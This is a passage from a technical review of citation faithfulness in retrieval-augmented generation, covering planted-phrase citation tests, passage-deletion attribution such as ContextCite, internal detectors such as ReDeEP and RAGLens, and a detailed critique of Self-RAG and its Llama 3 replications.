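Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 2024 model that the company Cohere trained to answer questions from documents. The model answered real search questions from five Wikipedia passages and cited its sources. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document and asked the question again. The phrase alone doesn't support the answer, so the model should have kept citing the original document.

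When the phrase was in a randomly chosen document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for documents that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

Wallat and colleagues report in their summary that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but their test measures only how often a few planted words can attract a citation. The original citation may well have pointed to the passage that the model used. A diverted citation doesn't show that the answer came from memory either, since the model could have taken the answer from one passage and cited another. The researchers also acknowledge that they assumed, without testing it, that the planted phrase doesn't change how the model reaches its answer.

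In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. They planted four consecutive words from the model's own sentence in a passage. As a control, they subtracted the rate at which the model cited the same passage without those words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

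Planting words in retrieved passages that the model had not cited moved the citation for 14.0% of statements on Natural Questions, the dataset Wallat and colleagues used. The rates were 14.8% and 9.1% on two other datasets with Wikipedia passages, and 2.9% on questions with web pages. The control rate is zero here because, without the planted words, the model receives its original prompt and gives its original answer.

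The control matters much more for passages that the answer already cites elsewhere. Counting citations of the altered passage anywhere in the answer gives rates of 79% to 90% with planting, but the unaltered answers cite those passages 100% of the time.

Differences in counting explain part of the gap between 14% and 57%. Wallat and colleagues left out the cases in which the new answer no longer contained the phrase, about a third of the total, while Khan and Bhuyan kept every case. Even if none of the omitted cases had involved a diverted citation, the rate for Command R+ would still be between 36% and 40%. The rest of the gap could come from differences in the model, the prompt or the words planted. Some planted words come close to being evidence. A passage that mentions the Joker and ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" might mislead a hurried reader too, though a careful one would prefer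 the article on Ledger.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. Two were about as easy to divert as the original model, and the third was slightly easier. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about seven percentage points, so a small improvement is possible. There is little reason to expect a large one, because the reward doesn't depend on which passage the model cites.

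### Removing passages

A more direct test is to delete the cited passage and measure how much the model's probability of writing the same statement falls. A large fall means the statement depended on the passage.

Deleting one passage at a time can mislead when two passages contain the same information. Suppose a system answers a question about the Tarn Street library from three passages. Passage A covers the building's history. Passage B, a leaflet, and passage C, the membership rules, both give the loan limit as twelve books. The model writes "Members may borrow twelve books at a time" and cites C. The invented figures below give the probability that the model writes that sentence with each combination of passages.

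| Passages in the prompt | Probability of the sentence | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 95% | 2.94 |
| B and C | 95% | 2.94 |
| A and C | 92% | 2.44 |
| C | 92% | 2.44 |
| A and B | 90% | 2.20 |
| B | 90% | 2.20 |
| A | 5% | −2.94 |
| None | 5% | −2.94 |

Deleting C alone lowers the probability only from 95% to 90%, as if C hardly mattered. Deleting B and C together lowers it to 5%. To use all the results at once, one can fit a simple model:

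log-odds ≈ w₀ + w_A·A + w_B·B + w_C·C.

Each letter is 1 if the passage is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). They suit a sum better than probabilities do because they can take any value. When the data include every combination of passages, the best-fitting weight for a passage is the average log-odds with the passage minus the average without it. For C this is 2.69 − (−0.37) = 3.06. The weight is 2.82 for B and 0 for A. The sentence therefore depended on B and C to a similar degree, and the citation to C is justified.

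In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) apply this method to single sentences of the retrieved text. One of their examples has 98 sentences, too many to try every combination, so they run the model on 32 random selections that include each sentence with probability one half. They then fit the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that sets small weights to zero. Thirty-two runs are enough because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. They checked the ranking on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, by removing the highest-weighted sentences. This lowered the statement's probability at least as much as removing sentences chosen by simpler methods, such as similarity of meaning.

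The weights can reveal a post-rationalised citation. If the model would write that Berlin is the capital of Germany with almost the same probability whatever the prompt contains, every passage gets a weight near zero, including the one it correctly cites. But a near-zero weight only shows that the model did not need the passage. The model may still have used the passage, even if it would have produced the same answer from memory without it. Deleting passages cannot distinguish this case from one in which the model ignored the passage.

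Repeated information remains a problem even with many deletions. In the library example, the fitted model predicts a probability of 14% with no passages, but the measured probability is 5%. If ten passages gave the loan limit, a random selection would leave out all ten only about once in a thousand runs. A set of 32 runs would probably never include that case, so the probability wouldn't collapse and the method would give all ten passages low weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe another failure with the text "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the model's own previous sentence, so the weights may not connect it to the document that gave the birth year. The method also takes 32 times as much computing as writing the answer, although the runs can be done in parallel.

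*CiteShade* (2026) uses deletion to check citations automatically. It removes each source in turn to find the one that most influences the answer, and raises an alarm if the cited source has much less influence. The right threshold for this gap depends heavily on the model. A threshold of zero suited one model, but on two others, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, it gave false alarms for 28% to 45% of answers. Thresholds fitted to those two models were so high that the check caught nothing.

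### Copying and memory inside the network

Researchers can also examine the network while it writes. A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token of text, and every layer of the network adds to that list. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, including those of the retrieved passages. Some of them, called copying heads, make the model more likely to output the token they attend to. Feed-forward layers work on one token's numbers at a time, and earlier research found that they hold much of what the model learned in training. If the library's rules give "twelve" and the model writes "ten", one would therefore expect weak copying, a strong contribution from the feed-forward layers, or both.

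Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, built a detector on this idea. For the passages, they take the tenth of the retrieved tokens that a head attends to most and measure how similar their internal numbers are to those of the answer token. The result is the context score. For memory, they convert the token's numbers into a prediction of the next word just before and just after a feed-forward layer. The memory score is the difference between the two predictions. Each token of the answer then gets

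hallucination score = α · (sum of memory scores) − β · (sum of context scores),

where the sums cover selected layers and heads, and α and β are positive weights tuned on labelled answers. The score of a whole answer is the average over its tokens. A second version compares longer chunks of text and usually works better.

Sun and colleagues developed the method on Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model. Of its 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher context scores in supported answers than in hallucinated ones. The later feed-forward layers contributed more when the model hallucinated.

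The usual measure for such detectors is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. On RAGTruth, a test set of answers with human labels, ReDeEP reached 0.746 for Llama-2-7B. A method that splits the answer into claims and has GPT-4o-mini check each one reached 0.729, so looking inside the network helped only a little. ReDeEP's lead was larger on Dolly, another test set, where it reached 0.795 and the best alternative reached 0.711. Most of the information came from the context score, which alone reached 0.710 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.618 for the memory score.

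When Llama-2-7B hallucinated, its attention heads had attended to the right part of the document in 77.5% of cases, as judged by GPT-4o. In those cases, the model had apparently found the relevant text but failed to use it. This is consistent with the conflict experiments, in which models received a clear passage and still answered from memory.

Sun and colleagues also looked at questions that the model could answer correctly without any documents. When it received the documents, its answers to these questions had higher context scores and lower memory scores than hallucinated answers did. A model that already knows an answer may therefore still use the passage, so a citation for a well-known fact is not necessarily post-rationalised.

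To test for cause, Sun and colleagues disrupted the copying heads and multiplied the output of the selected feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes made correct answers less likely, and had a larger effect than the same changes to neighbouring components. This shows that the selected components matter for writing a supported answer. It is weaker evidence that they cause ordinary hallucinations, because damaging any important part of a network may spoil its output. The best selection ranged from one head and one layer in one setting to three heads and 30 layers in another, so the method has not isolated a fixed mechanism.

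### Features that accompany unsupported text

A single number inside a language model usually helps represent many unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's numbers as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. These entries are called features, and many of them each respond to one recognisable thing.

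*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) uses such features in a detector called RAGLens. The detector records the highest value each feature reaches in the answer and keeps the thousand or so features most informative about human labels. It uses a separate curve to convert each feature's value into a contribution, then adds the contributions to estimate the risk that the answer contains unsupported text. A user can therefore see which features raised the estimate and at which words.

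In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, one feature activates when the model is about to write an unsupported number or date, such as after "at the age of" when the document gives no age. Another activates on words that the document supports. The researchers also examined how a feature for unsupported figures responded to a summary that dated a medal's renewal to January 2021, when the article gave no year. The feature's activity at the date dropped sharply when they added "2021" to the article, but stayed high when they added "2023" instead. At least in cases like this one, the feature responds to the relation between answer and document, not just to the presence of a number.

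The detector clearly outperformed ReDeEP in three of four comparisons and narrowly in the other.

| Answers tested | AUC of ReDeEP | AUC of RAGLens |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 0.746 | 0.841 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | 0.824 | 0.896 |
| Dolly, Llama-2-7B | 0.795 | 0.876 |
| Dolly, Llama-2-13B | 0.842 | 0.857 |

Detectors perform worse when the training and test material differ. With Llama-2-7B, a detector trained on RAGTruth scored 0.80 on a set of news summaries, but one trained on the summaries scored only 0.53 on RAGTruth, barely better than guessing. Varied training examples evidently matter, and a company with unusual documents would need its own labelled answers.

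Changing the features by hand gave mixed results. When Xiong and colleagues forced the feature for unsupported numbers to a high value, Llama-3.1-8B wrote "an unspecified age". When they switched it off, the model invented an age of 25. The opposite should have happened if the feature caused hallucination. The researchers think it reflects the model's awareness that a number may lack support. Other features become active only after the false word appears, too late to prevent it. A feature can therefore predict hallucination well without causing it.

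Feedback from the detector worked better. The researchers told Llama-2-7B which words looked unsupported and asked it to revise its answers. In a sample of 45, human annotators found hallucinations in 71% of the originals and 56% of the revisions.

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trace each part of an answer back to the text that contributed to it. Unsupported parts tend to draw more on the model's earlier words and less on the documents. A small classifier trained on these traces outperformed earlier detectors overall on RAGTruth and Dolly, again with Llama models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

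None of these detectors is designed to find post-rationalised citations. They are trained on labels that identify text the documents don't support. If a model writes a supported statement from memory and cites the right passage, that counts as a good answer in the training data.

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) study what makes a model add a citation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket. In one example, the question asks for Uganda's capital and the relevant document states that it is Kampala. The word "Uganda" in the question is identical in both runs, yet replacing its internal values was enough to switch the citation on or off. Early layers apparently mark the name as one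 that the document also mentions, and this mark strongly affects whether the model later cites the document.

The values at the answer word, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences. The decision to cite therefore seems partly separate from the process that produces the answer. That would help explain why planted words attract citations, since they often include a name from the answer. But the evidence comes from one small model and very short documents. When van Dort and Heuss strengthened the same components on questions that need several documents, the share of answers citing exactly the right ones rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

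### Larger and newer models

These studies provide little evidence about the strongest current models. ReDeEP and RAGLens used models of at most 13 billion parameters, and the largest model in the ContextCite experiments was Llama-3-70B, from 2024. This is partly because detectors that read a model's internal values need a copy of the model, which companies do not provide for their leading systems. ContextCite needs only the probability of each word, but some commercial services withhold that too.

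One way around this is to run a closed model's answer and its documents through an open model and read the open model's features. Xiong and colleagues applied their detectors to other models' text this way, and the detectors did better than asking the same open models for a verdict. Such a detector can flag unsupported text, but it can't show where the closed model got a statement, because it uses only the open model's features.

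Deletion can also work without probabilities, by comparing the new answer with the old one. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) does this with closed models on 100 medical exam questions, blanking out one step of reasoning at a time and recording whether the final answer changes. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) applies removal to newer open models, including Qwen3.5-27B, and finds that it makes their explanations more closely match what influenced their answers. Both studies concern explanations, but the same procedure would suit citations wherever the tester controls the passages. It would be harder to apply to an agent that searches repeatedly, because deleting one page could change every later search.

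## Self-RAG: a model trained to judge its passages and its own sentences

*SELF-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains the language model itself to judge each passage it receives and the sentences it writes, whereas ReDeEP and RAGLens leave the model unchanged and add a separate detector. The SELF-RAG model records its judgements in its output, and a search procedure uses them to choose between alternative sentences.

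Asai and colleagues saw two faults in ordinary RAG. It retrieves a fixed number of passages even when a request needs none, such as an essay about a personal experience, and developers often don't train the model to follow the passages. They tested Self-RAG on Llama 2 models from 2023, so their scores are out of date.

### Four kinds of reflection token

Asai and colleagues added reflection tokens to the model's vocabulary, the fixed set of tokens it can write, so the model can output a judgment the same way it outputs a word.

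| Token | Based on | Values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | The question and any text written so far | Yes, no, continue | Whether to search. "Continue" means keep using the passage already retrieved. |
| IsRel | The question and one passage | Relevant, irrelevant | Whether the passage has useful information for the question |
| IsSup | The question, one passage and the new text | Fully supported, partially supported, no support | Whether the passage supports the text |
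| IsUse | The question and the answer | 1 to 5 | Whether the answer seems helpful |

The first three apply to a segment of text, which is one sentence in these experiments, and IsUse applies to the whole answer.

The IsSup token rates faithfulness. Its lowest value covers both contradiction and missing evidence, so a sentence that gets the Tarn Street library's opening year wrong would get the same mark as one that names an architect the page never mentions. No token records whether a statement is true. IsUse rates helpfulness regardless of accuracy, and a sentence that repeats an out-of-date closing time from the library's page would count as fully supported.

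Asai and colleagues released their software with sample outputs. In these, the model answers without searching when asked which of Twitter, Instagram and WhatsApp is the odd one out, but calls for retrieval when asked how llamas differ from alpacas. Given a passage about alpacas, it marks the passage relevant, copies one sentence from it word for word, marks that sentence fully supported and rates the answer 5. The copied sentence is faithful to the passage, but as Gao and colleagues noted, copying is also an easy way to get high citation scores.

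### Training the critic and the generator

Asai and colleagues trained two models, a critic and a generator. The critic learned to assign reflection tokens to existing text, and the generator then learned from text that the critic had labelled. Only the generator is needed to answer questions.

Paying people to label every sentence would have been expensive, so the researchers asked GPT-4 to do it, with separate instructions and worked examples for each type of token. They checked 20 labels of each type by hand. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to predict GPT-4's labels and tested it on labels it had not seen.

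| Token | Labels from GPT-4 | GPT-4's agreement with the researchers | Critic's agreement with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | 12,594 | 95% | 93.8% |
| IsRel | 19,317 | 95% | 80.2% |
| IsSup | 11,181 | 90% | 93.5% |
| IsUse | 3,831 | 80% | 73.5% |

The paper's main text reports that the critic's agreement is above 90% for most types of token, but its figures show this for only two of the four. Most disagreements about IsUse matter less because they were between neighbouring ratings, such as 4 and 5.

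The generator's training data began as about 146,000 requests with existing answers. About 63% came from general instruction collections and the rest from knowledge tasks, such as answering questions and checking facts. A program then added passages and tokens to each answer.

1. The critic decides whether documents would help with the request. If not, it adds only a rating for usefulness.
2. If they would, the retriever searches with both the request and the finished answer, and the program splits the answer into sentences. For each sentence, the critic decides whether it needs a passage.
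3. For a sentence that does, the retriever finds several passages, and the critic rates each one for relevance and support.
4. The program inserts a passage that is relevant and at least partially supports the sentence. If several qualify, it takes the one the retriever ranked highest. If none does, it inserts one at random, along with the critic's unfavourable verdict.
5. The critic rates the usefulness of the whole answer.

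For example, in one training answer about when a manager has to delegate tasks, several sentences have no passage. One sentence follows an encyclopaedia entry on delegation and is labelled "partially supported". Another follows a passage about software design workshops, which the critic marked irrelevant.

The generator, also a Llama 2 model, learns from this material by ordinary next-token prediction. If x is the request, y the answer and r the reflection tokens, training maximises the average of

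log p(y, r | x).

The model receives the inserted passages as input, but the researchers excluded them from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The model therefore learns to use passages without learning to write them. Because the critic runs only before this training, the procedure takes much less computation than reinforcement learning from human feedback, which needs a separate reward model throughout training.

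In this training data, the answers came first, and the program then looked for passages to support them. The citations are therefore post-rationalised by the definition that Wallat and colleagues use. However, the generator receives each passage before its sentence, so it can still learn to take its wording from the passage.

Some evidence suggests that it did. Asai and colleagues took questions that several models had answered correctly and checked whether the answer appeared in the retrieved passages. The answer was missing for only 2% of Self-RAG's correct answers, compared with 15% to 20% for Llama 2 chat and two versions of Alpaca, an instruction-trained model. Most of the missing answers presumably came from parametric memory. Answers that do appear in a passage may have come from memory too, so the test gives only a rough minimum for reliance on memory.

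### How the model chooses each sentence

Before each sentence, the model estimates the probability of each value of the Retrieve token. The system searches if

p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) > δ,

where δ is a threshold that the user sets. The default is 0.2, which favours searching. If "yes" has a probability of 0.15 and "no" has 0.45, the ratio is 0.25, and the system searches even though the model considers "no" three times as likely. For questions that require citations, Asai and colleagues set the threshold to 0, which makes the system search every time. Their software normally retrieves only once for a short answer.

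If the system doesn't search, the model writes the next sentence as any language model would. If it does, the retriever returns five or ten passages, depending on the task, and the model processes each in a separate run, with none of the other retrieved passages in the prompt. In each run, the model judges whether the passage is relevant, writes a candidate for the next sentence, and judges how well the passage supports that sentence and how useful the sentence is. Ordinary RAG puts all the passages into one prompt and produces one continuation.

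The score of a candidate sentence y based on passage d is

f = p(y | x, d, earlier text) + w_rel · s_rel + w_sup · s_sup + w_use · s_use.

The default weights are 1.0 for relevance, 1.0 for support and 0.5 for usefulness. The scores s use the probabilities of all the possible values, which carry more information than the single token the model would emit. The probabilities for each type of token are first scaled to add up to 1. Then

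s_rel = p(relevant),

s_sup = p(fully supported) + 0.5 · p(partially supported),

and s_use is the average of the five ratings' values, weighted by their probabilities. Ratings from 1 to 5 have the values −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

These formulas come from the paper's appendix. The main text describes each score as the probability of the best value, which would give partial support no credit. Because the formulas give it half credit, a sentence that is certainly only partially supported scores 0.5, the same as one that is equally likely to have full support or none. These cases differ for someone relying on the answer, because the first sentence definitely contains something the passage doesn't support.

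The system keeps the two best partial answers, extends each with new candidates for the next sentence, and again keeps the best two. This beam search, with a width of two, allows a sentence that ranked second at one step to end up in the final answer if it leads to a better continuation. The system returns the answer with the highest score.

Suppose someone asks how many books members of the Tarn Street library can borrow. Passage A is the membership rules, which allow twelve books at a time. Passage B is a leaflet that says loans last three weeks but doesn't say how many books members can borrow. From B, the model writes that members may borrow ten books for three weeks, taking "ten" from memory. It assigns this sentence a higher probability than the one it writes from A, and rates it as more useful because it includes the loan period. The scores below are invented.

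| | Probability of the sentence | Relevance | Support | Usefulness | Total at default weights | Total with support weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: twelve books | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.35 | 1.95 |
| B: ten books for three weeks | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.15 | 2.00 |

At the default weights, A totals 0.30 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 2.35, so A, the supported sentence, scores higher. Halving the weight on support lowers A's total by 0.40 and B's by only 0.15, so B, the sentence with the invented number, then scores higher. The two tie at a weight of 0.6. A user can change the weights without retraining the model, or add a rule that discards any sentence marked as having no support.

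Sentence length also affects the balance, because a sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks quickly as the sentence gets longer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a twenty-token sentence has a probability of 0.12 and a forty-token sentence 0.015. If the formula is taken literally, the choice between long sentences therefore depends almost entirely on the model's ratings of relevance, support and usefulness.

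### Results in 2023

Asai and colleagues tested models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on six tasks. One was PopQA, a set of short questions about obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages have fewer than 100 views a month. Another was PubHealth, in which the model judges whether health claims are true. A third was writing biographies, scored by FActScore as the share of claims that are supported. They also used ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need a longer answer covering several possibilities, and checked the citations in those answers with ALCE's entailment model.

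| Model, with retrieval | PopQA | PubHealth | Biographies | ASQA, correctness | ASQA, citation precision | ASQA, citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG 7B | 54.9 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 30.0 | 66.9 | 67.8 |
| Self-RAG 13B | 55.8 | 74.5 | 80.2 | 31.7 | 70.3 | 71.3 |
| ChatGPT | 50.8 | 54.7 | not reported | 40.7 | 65.1 | 76.6 |
| Llama 2 chat 13B | 51.8 | 52.1 | 79.9 | 32.8 | 19.8 | 36.1 |
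| Alpaca 13B | 46.1 | 51.1 | 77.7 | 34.8 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, same training answers | 48.7 | 64.3 | 78.2 | 31.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

The most informative comparison is with the model in the last row, which was trained on the same requests and answers as Self-RAG but without passages or reflection tokens, and received passages only at test time. Self-RAG 7B outscored it by about 6 points on PopQA, 8 on PubHealth and 3 on biographies, so the training answers alone don't explain Self-RAG's advantage.

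The largest difference by far is in citations, where Self-RAG scored more than nine times as high as the model trained on the same answers. But that model had never seen a passage or a citation in training. Alpaca had no special training in citing either, only an instruction to cite its sources. Scores of 2% to 8% suggest that these models mostly failed to produce usable citations. ChatGPT, which could follow the instruction, did about as well as Self-RAG.

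Self-RAG's design also makes citation much easier. The model writes each candidate sentence from a single passage, so the software can cite that passage without the model having to choose among several. This probably explains why the system's citation precision and recall are almost equal. If every sentence has exactly one citation, ALCE's rules give the citation a precision score of 1 exactly when the sentence has a recall score of 1. Using a single passage should also make it harder to divert citations with words planted in another passage, the weakness that Wallat and colleagues found in Command R+, although nobody appears to have tested this.

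The paper reports that Self-RAG beat ChatGPT in citation precision, which it describes as whether the cited evidence fully supports a claim. That description is closer to the definition of citation recall. ChatGPT scored higher on recall than the larger Self-RAG model, 76.6 to 71.3. Its sentences were therefore more often fully supported, but it attached more citations that didn't help support them.

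The paper also describes Self-RAG as the best of the openly available models on every task, but Alpaca 13B scored higher for correctness on ASQA, with 34.8 against 31.7 for the larger Self-RAG model. Correctness here is the share of the accepted short answers that appear in the text. Self-RAG's answers were better documented than Alpaca's. Its training data included 3,897 examples from ASQA, so the format was not new to it.

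### What each part contributed

Asai and colleagues removed parts of Self-RAG one at a time to find out which ones matter, using a 7B model trained on 50,000 examples. For ASQA, they used only 150 questions and measured whether the answers were correct, but not the quality of their citations.

| Version | PopQA | PubHealth | ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 45.5 | 73.5 | 32.1 |
| Trained without passages | 43.6 | 67.8 | 31.0 |
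| Trained with one passage and no reflection tokens | 42.6 | 72.0 | 18.1 |
| Never retrieves when answering | 24.7 | 73.0 | not tested |
| Retrieves only if the model predicts "yes" | 28.3 | 72.6 | not tested |
| Uses only the top passage | 41.8 | 73.1 | 28.6 |
| Leaves IsSup out of the score | 44.1 | 73.2 | 30.6 |

On PubHealth, turning off retrieval lowered the score by only half a point, so the model's strong result on health claims came almost entirely from training. On PopQA, by contrast, retrieval accounted for nearly half of the correct answers.

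The model was poor at deciding when to search. The published results depend on a low threshold that largely overrides its own yes-or-no prediction. When the researchers used that prediction instead, PopQA accuracy fell from 45.5% to 28.3%, close to the score with no retrieval. PopQA's questions are about obscure subjects, which a small model should nearly always look up. The labels used to train the model may be part of the reason. The researchers asked GPT-4 whether documents would help with a request, but GPT-4 had no information about which facts Llama 2 had learned. The Retrieve token therefore reflects the kind of question more than any gap in the model's own memory.

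Leaving IsSup out of the score lowered correctness by 1.4 points on PopQA, 0.3 on PubHealth and 1.5 on ASQA. The paper treats this as evidence that the support check matters, but the differences are small, and 150 questions are too few to establish a gap of 1.5 points. The check was also designed for faithfulness, which correctness measures only indirectly.

A better test is to change the weight on the model's support judgments (IsSup) and measure citation precision. When Asai and colleagues raised this weight, citation precision on ASQA went up. A separate entailment model with 11 billion parameters scored the citations, so the improvement doesn't rest only on the model's own judgments, and IsSup evidently carries information about support.

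The higher weight also made the text less fluent, as measured by MAUVE, which compares generated text with human writing. Asai and colleagues explain that longer and more fluent answers tend to contain more claims that their citations don't fully support. Liu and colleagues had found a similar conflict between fluency and citation support in commercial search engines. This tendency also appears to explain why the smaller Self-RAG model beat the larger one on biographies, since the smaller model often wrote shorter and more closely grounded text.

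### How far the model checks itself

Self-RAG generates tokens that rate its own sentences, and annotators who checked a small sample mostly agreed with the ratings. Asai and colleagues gave the annotators 50 samples from the PopQA and biography outputs and asked whether the answers were plausible and supported, and whether the tokens were correct.

| | PopQA | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Answer plausible and supported | 92.5% | 70.0% |
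| IsRel correct | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| IsSup correct | 90.0% | 85.0% |

The first row leaves out answers that the model marked as irrelevant or unsupported. Even so, 30% of the remaining biographies failed. With a sample this small, a figure such as 85% could easily be off by ten points.

The biographies can contain sentences with no support token. One begins by calling Sergei Bodrov a Russian film director, which the passage supports, and the model marks the sentence as supported. It then outputs "continue" and adds two more sentences, giving his birthplace as Moscow and calling him president of a guild of film producers. The passage contains neither claim. The printed output has no support token for these two sentences, so readers get no warning about them, and the annotators recorded the model's tokens as correct even though they judged the answer only partly supported.

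When the model does judge its own sentence, it can repeat the mistake it made in writing it. Asked who wrote *The Lie*, it retrieved a passage about *Lying*, an essay by Sam Harris. It marked the passage relevant, named Harris as the author, marked that answer fully supported and gave it the top rating for usefulness. All of these judgements depend on treating the two titles as the same. The same network writes the sentence and judges it from the same passage, so if it misreads the passage when writing, it is likely to misread it again when judging.

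Another example is among the outputs that the paper presents as well supported. Asked when Sunday became the seventh day of the week, the model answers that Constantine made it so by adopting Sunday as a day of rest in AD 321, and it marks the sentence fully supported. The printed passage mentions the day of rest but not Sunday's position in the week, which the model seems to have taken from the wording of the question.

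The check does catch some errors. In a biography of the banker Rory Tapner, the model wrote that he had been chief executive of Coutts since 2010, although the passage reports that he stepped down in 2015. The model labelled its sentence contradictory, but the sentence still appears in the output. Under the default settings, a poor verdict lowers a candidate's score without ruling it out, so the system returns the highest-scoring candidate even if all of them are poor. The formula has no option to abstain, although a developer could use the hard rule to remove unsupported sentences. The training data doesn't encourage abstention either, because when no retrieved passage supported a sentence, the program kept it and recorded the lack of support.

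The generator learned to make these verdicts by imitating the critic, which had learned from GPT-4's labels. GPT-4 agreed with the researchers on 90% of the 20 support labels they checked by hand, and the critic agreed with GPT-4 on 93.5% of support labels. If their errors are independent, the critic would agree with the researchers on roughly 84% (0.90 × 0.935), though 20 labels are too few for a precise estimate. The generator can add further errors when it imitates the critic.

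The instructions to GPT-4 were also inconsistent. They reserve "fully supported" for text almost identical to part of the passage, but their worked example gives that label to a sentence listing four uses of word embeddings, including text classification and understanding synonyms. The passage mentions neither, although it does mention sentiment analysis, a kind of text classification. A critic trained on such labels may well learn to accept sentences that go somewhat beyond their source.

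Self-RAG judges one passage at a time, so its scoring favours sentences that rest on a single source, even when the question calls for combining two. The earlier library sentence on Saturday hours and loans needed two passages to support it. Self-RAG would compare it with each passage separately and should find only partial support both times. The model also can't directly detect when two retrieved passages contradict each other, because it writes each candidate sentence from only one of them. The contradiction can only show up indirectly, as competing sentences with similar scores.

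Asai and colleagues acknowledge that Self-RAG can still produce text that its citations don't fully support. They suggest that the tokens may help users find factual errors. For this to work, the tokens would need to cover every sentence, and users would need to know that about one in ten of the model's judgments of support was wrong on short answers, and a larger share on biographies.

### Replications on Llama 3

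The original comparison did not show how much of Self-RAG's advantage came from its reflection tokens and how much from weaker competitors. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison in *RAGLAB*. They retrained Self-RAG on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, using the data Asai and colleagues released. For the competing methods, they fine-tuned the same base models on the same data with the special tokens removed. All the methods used the same retriever and the 2018 edition of Wikipedia. The table compares plain RAG, which retrieves once and answers, with Self-RAG set to retrieve every time.

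| Benchmark | Plain RAG, 8B | Self-RAG, 8B | Plain RAG, 70B | Self-RAG, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 38.8 | 38.0 | 39.6 | 45.2 |
| HotpotQA | 28.2 | 23.0 | 33.8 | 40.6 |
| ARC (school science) | 69.2 | 58.6 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| PubHealth | 66.2 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 79.4 |
| Biographies | 83.7 | 70.6 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
| ASQA, correctness | 23.8 | 32.3 | 27.6 | 46.0 |

Zhang and colleagues compared Self-RAG with plain RAG on ten benchmarks. With 8-billion-parameter models, close to the size of the original Self-RAG models, plain RAG scored higher on seven. With 70-billion-parameter models, Self-RAG scored higher on eight and tied on one. Each score comes from 500 questions, so gaps of two or three points mean little, but several gaps are much larger.

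The change with size could mean that a larger model makes better use of the reflection tokens. It could also come from the training, since Zhang and colleagues adjusted all the weights of the smaller model but trained only a small set of added weights for the larger one. The comparison also depends on the scoring. At 70 billion parameters, Self-RAG was ahead on PopQA by accuracy but scored only 16.8 on F1, which penalises extra words, while plain RAG scored 39.0. Self-RAG's answers were probably longer, which gives them more chances to include the right name.

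The biographies are the most relevant result for faithfulness, although FActScore checks claims against Wikipedia and not only against the retrieved passages. Self-RAG led on them in the original paper, but it trailed by 13 points at 8 billion parameters and had almost no lead at 70 billion. Letting the larger model decide when to retrieve lowered its biography score from 84.0 to 77.1 and its ASQA score from 46.0 to 39.8, but raised its PopQA score from 45.2 to 48.8, so the effect depends on the task. The published tables contain no citation scores, so the largest improvement in the original paper has no matching test.

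The lower PopQA scores are partly due to the document collection. Asai and colleagues found that the 2018 Wikipedia lacked articles on some of the subjects, so they used a 2020 edition.

Comparisons with ChatGPT are less stable. In the original paper, ChatGPT with retrieval scored 50.8 on PopQA, about four points below the smaller Self-RAG model. *RankRAG* (2024) reports 57.0 for a later version of GPT-3.5 with a different retrieval setup, slightly above both Self-RAG models. Old comparisons with closed models are difficult to rerun because companies change or withdraw the models. *A Reproducibility Study of Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) had this difficulty when retesting MetaRAG, a related method. The relative trends held, but MetaRAG generally scored lower than first reported and several competing methods scored higher. Changes to GPT-3.5 were one possible reason.

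Other groups have retrained Self-RAG on newer open models. *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its own method with versions based on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Self-RAG is harder to test on leading commercial models. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their GPT-3.5 experiment because outside researchers cannot add special tokens to a closed model during training.

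## After Self-RAG: separate graders and search agents trained by reward

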